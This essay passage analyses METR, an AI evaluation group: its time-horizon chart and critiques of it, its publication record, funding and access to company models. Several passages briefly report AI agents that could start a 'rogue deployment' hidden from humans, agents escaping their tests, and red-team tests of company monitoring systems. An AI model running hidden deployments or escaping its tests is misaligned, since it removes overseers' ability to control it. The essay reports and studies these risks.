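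Outsiders who have checked the statistics mostly trust the trend more than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

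On 20 November 2026 METR published new figures based on longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

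METR's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is cost. The tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of paid work, and the next generation of models might solve those tasks as well. Kwa had also pointed out that companies can train their models on any kind of task that a computer can score. Success on such tasks may therefore exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere.

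METR responded by adding work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America describes two examples. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did so less well than people. Neither result is easy to plot on the chart METR is known for.

A day later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Despite the title, the comparison is mainly evidence against extending a benchmark trend to work the benchmark doesn't contain, which is close to what Kwa had warned about.

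### What METR published from 2023 to 2026

If the chart's fame had drawn METR away from its purpose, a growing share of its publications should be about general AI progress. METR's lists of research, updates and research notes, plus a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, contain 100 items up to 30 November 2026. Eighteen are job advertisements, news about METR, submissions to governments and similar pieces. The table groups the other 82 by subject.

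"Danger" covers tests of named models for dangerous abilities, and studies of threats, misbehaviour and incidents. "Capability" covers benchmarks, testing tools, productivity and forecasts. "Safeguards" covers reviews of companies' risk reports, policies and monitoring, as well as METR's own research on monitoring.

| | Danger | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
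| 2025, reports and updates | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 2025, research notes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026, reports and updates | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2026, research notes | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Capability work took its largest share in 2024, the year before the chart appeared. But five of that year's nine capability items came out on one day in March as parts of a guide to testing for dangerous autonomy, and one could reasonably count them under danger instead. Capability's share would then have hardly changed, at a third of the items in 2024, about a quarter of the full reports and updates in 2025, and a third of the items in 2026. Work on safeguards grew more clearly, from nothing in 2024 to seven or eight substantial pieces a year.

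The research notes are the exception, since 15 of the 18 from 2026 deal with capability. But only four of those 15 concern the time horizon. Seven are forecasts or studies of whether AI is speeding up research, including AI research itself, which METR regards as a route to losing control. The notes are also preliminary, often by one or two people, and the list begins only in August 2025.

Counting titles is crude because it gives a short note the same weight as the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered four companies. METR does not publish the staff hours spent on each publication. But its stated plans are consistent with the count. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November divided the organisation's work into risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments and listed all three among their purposes.

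### Did the chart change the work?

METR was already building and publishing test tasks in 2024, so public demand for one number cannot have started its capability research. The research had a safety purpose. A model that fails at any task longer than a few minutes can't run a hidden operation for weeks, so an evaluator who can establish this limit has little need to know the model's motives. METR's early evaluations relied heavily on such reasoning. For example, it found no evidence that DeepSeek-R1 had dangerous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

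Reassurance based on models' low ability weakens as they improve. In the Frontier Risk Report, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Once evaluators can no longer rely on low ability, they have to examine what agents try to do and whether the company would notice. Improvements in models therefore explain the growth of METR's work on safeguards better than METR's reputation does.

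METR marked the top of its own scale as unreliable, and at one point in 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A full measurement takes at least a week or two, and METR tends to give priority to evaluations that help to assess risks from autonomous AI. If this were goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end in itself, METR would have kept extending the line on its chart because people were waiting for it, even after it stopped being informative. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, but METR's staff had already been writing about the same problem for months.

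The demand for a number still had some effect on METR. It lists the time-horizon study first among its achievements for donors, ahead of the Frontier Risk Report. Its researchers also have to spend time correcting misreadings of the chart that would matter little if fewer people used it. These are drawbacks of being well known, but they don't amount to a change in the organisation's purpose.

The larger gap is between METR's purpose and how other people use its results. An investor might use the chart to judge how fast the industry is growing, which is a different question from whether anyone will lose control of an AI system. For this audience, METR has come to publish a general index of AI progress, a role that appears in neither of its statements of purpose. The role is only partly unintended, because METR promised in its launch post a metric that mattered for "real-world impact".

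### Access, money and the limits of fame

METR has no power to demand a model, a document or an interview. The government testers in London and Washington also lack this power, but they have an official standing that METR does not. METR can measure a public model without the developer's permission, and its policy is to publish any estimate for such a model that it is confident in. It needs a company's consent to examine anything internal.

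METR gained its first access to models and its first large grant before it was famous. It was testing models before their release in early 2025, when the chart did not yet exist. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts METR's share of the grant, announced in October 2024, at about $17 million. The $71 million in commitments came within six months in 2026. The New York Times profile appeared in that period, but so did Mythos and the first reports of agents escaping their tests, so donors had other reasons to give.

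METR takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates. Some of its funding comes from the British AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from its EU contract. Refusing company money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company could still make METR's work slower and more expensive by withdrawing access.

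The terms of that access have improved. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR reported they had no editorial control. In March and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let a METR employee spend three weeks testing the systems they use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found weaknesses, and METR published accounts of them.

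METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much evidence such an agreement can keep from readers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, and have to take METR's word for what it implied.

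METR's reputation helps here, because people are more likely to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence if it comes from an organisation known for publishing its data and correcting its mistakes. It also helps METR get a hearing. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which METR had helped to investigate. But METR earned its reputation with a chart based on data anyone can check, and it now relies on that reputation to support findings that outsiders can't check. If one of those findings proved badly wrong, people would probably trust the rest of its work less.

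Publicity is also the only penalty METR can impose. It can report that a company hid something or refused access, which may persuade a company that cares about its reputation to comply. But a company that doesn't care can stop cooperating, and METR would then have only its chart and the models available to the public.

### The five questions

| Question | METR's own work | Other people's use of the chart |
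|---|---|---|
| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Assess whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks | Inform people about those risks before anyone develops transformative AI |
| What did it later do? | Kept measuring capability at much the same rate and did more work on safeguards | Supplied what became a general index of AI progress |
| Which audience wanted the change? | No outside audience clearly asked for it first | Forecasters, journalists and investors |
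| Did anyone with authority order it? | METR's own leaders planned and announced it, with no political principal above them | No, though METR encouraged forecasts from the start |
| Which rival explanation fits? | More capable models, which made low ability a weaker reassurance | The speed of AI progress, and the appeal of a measure in hours |
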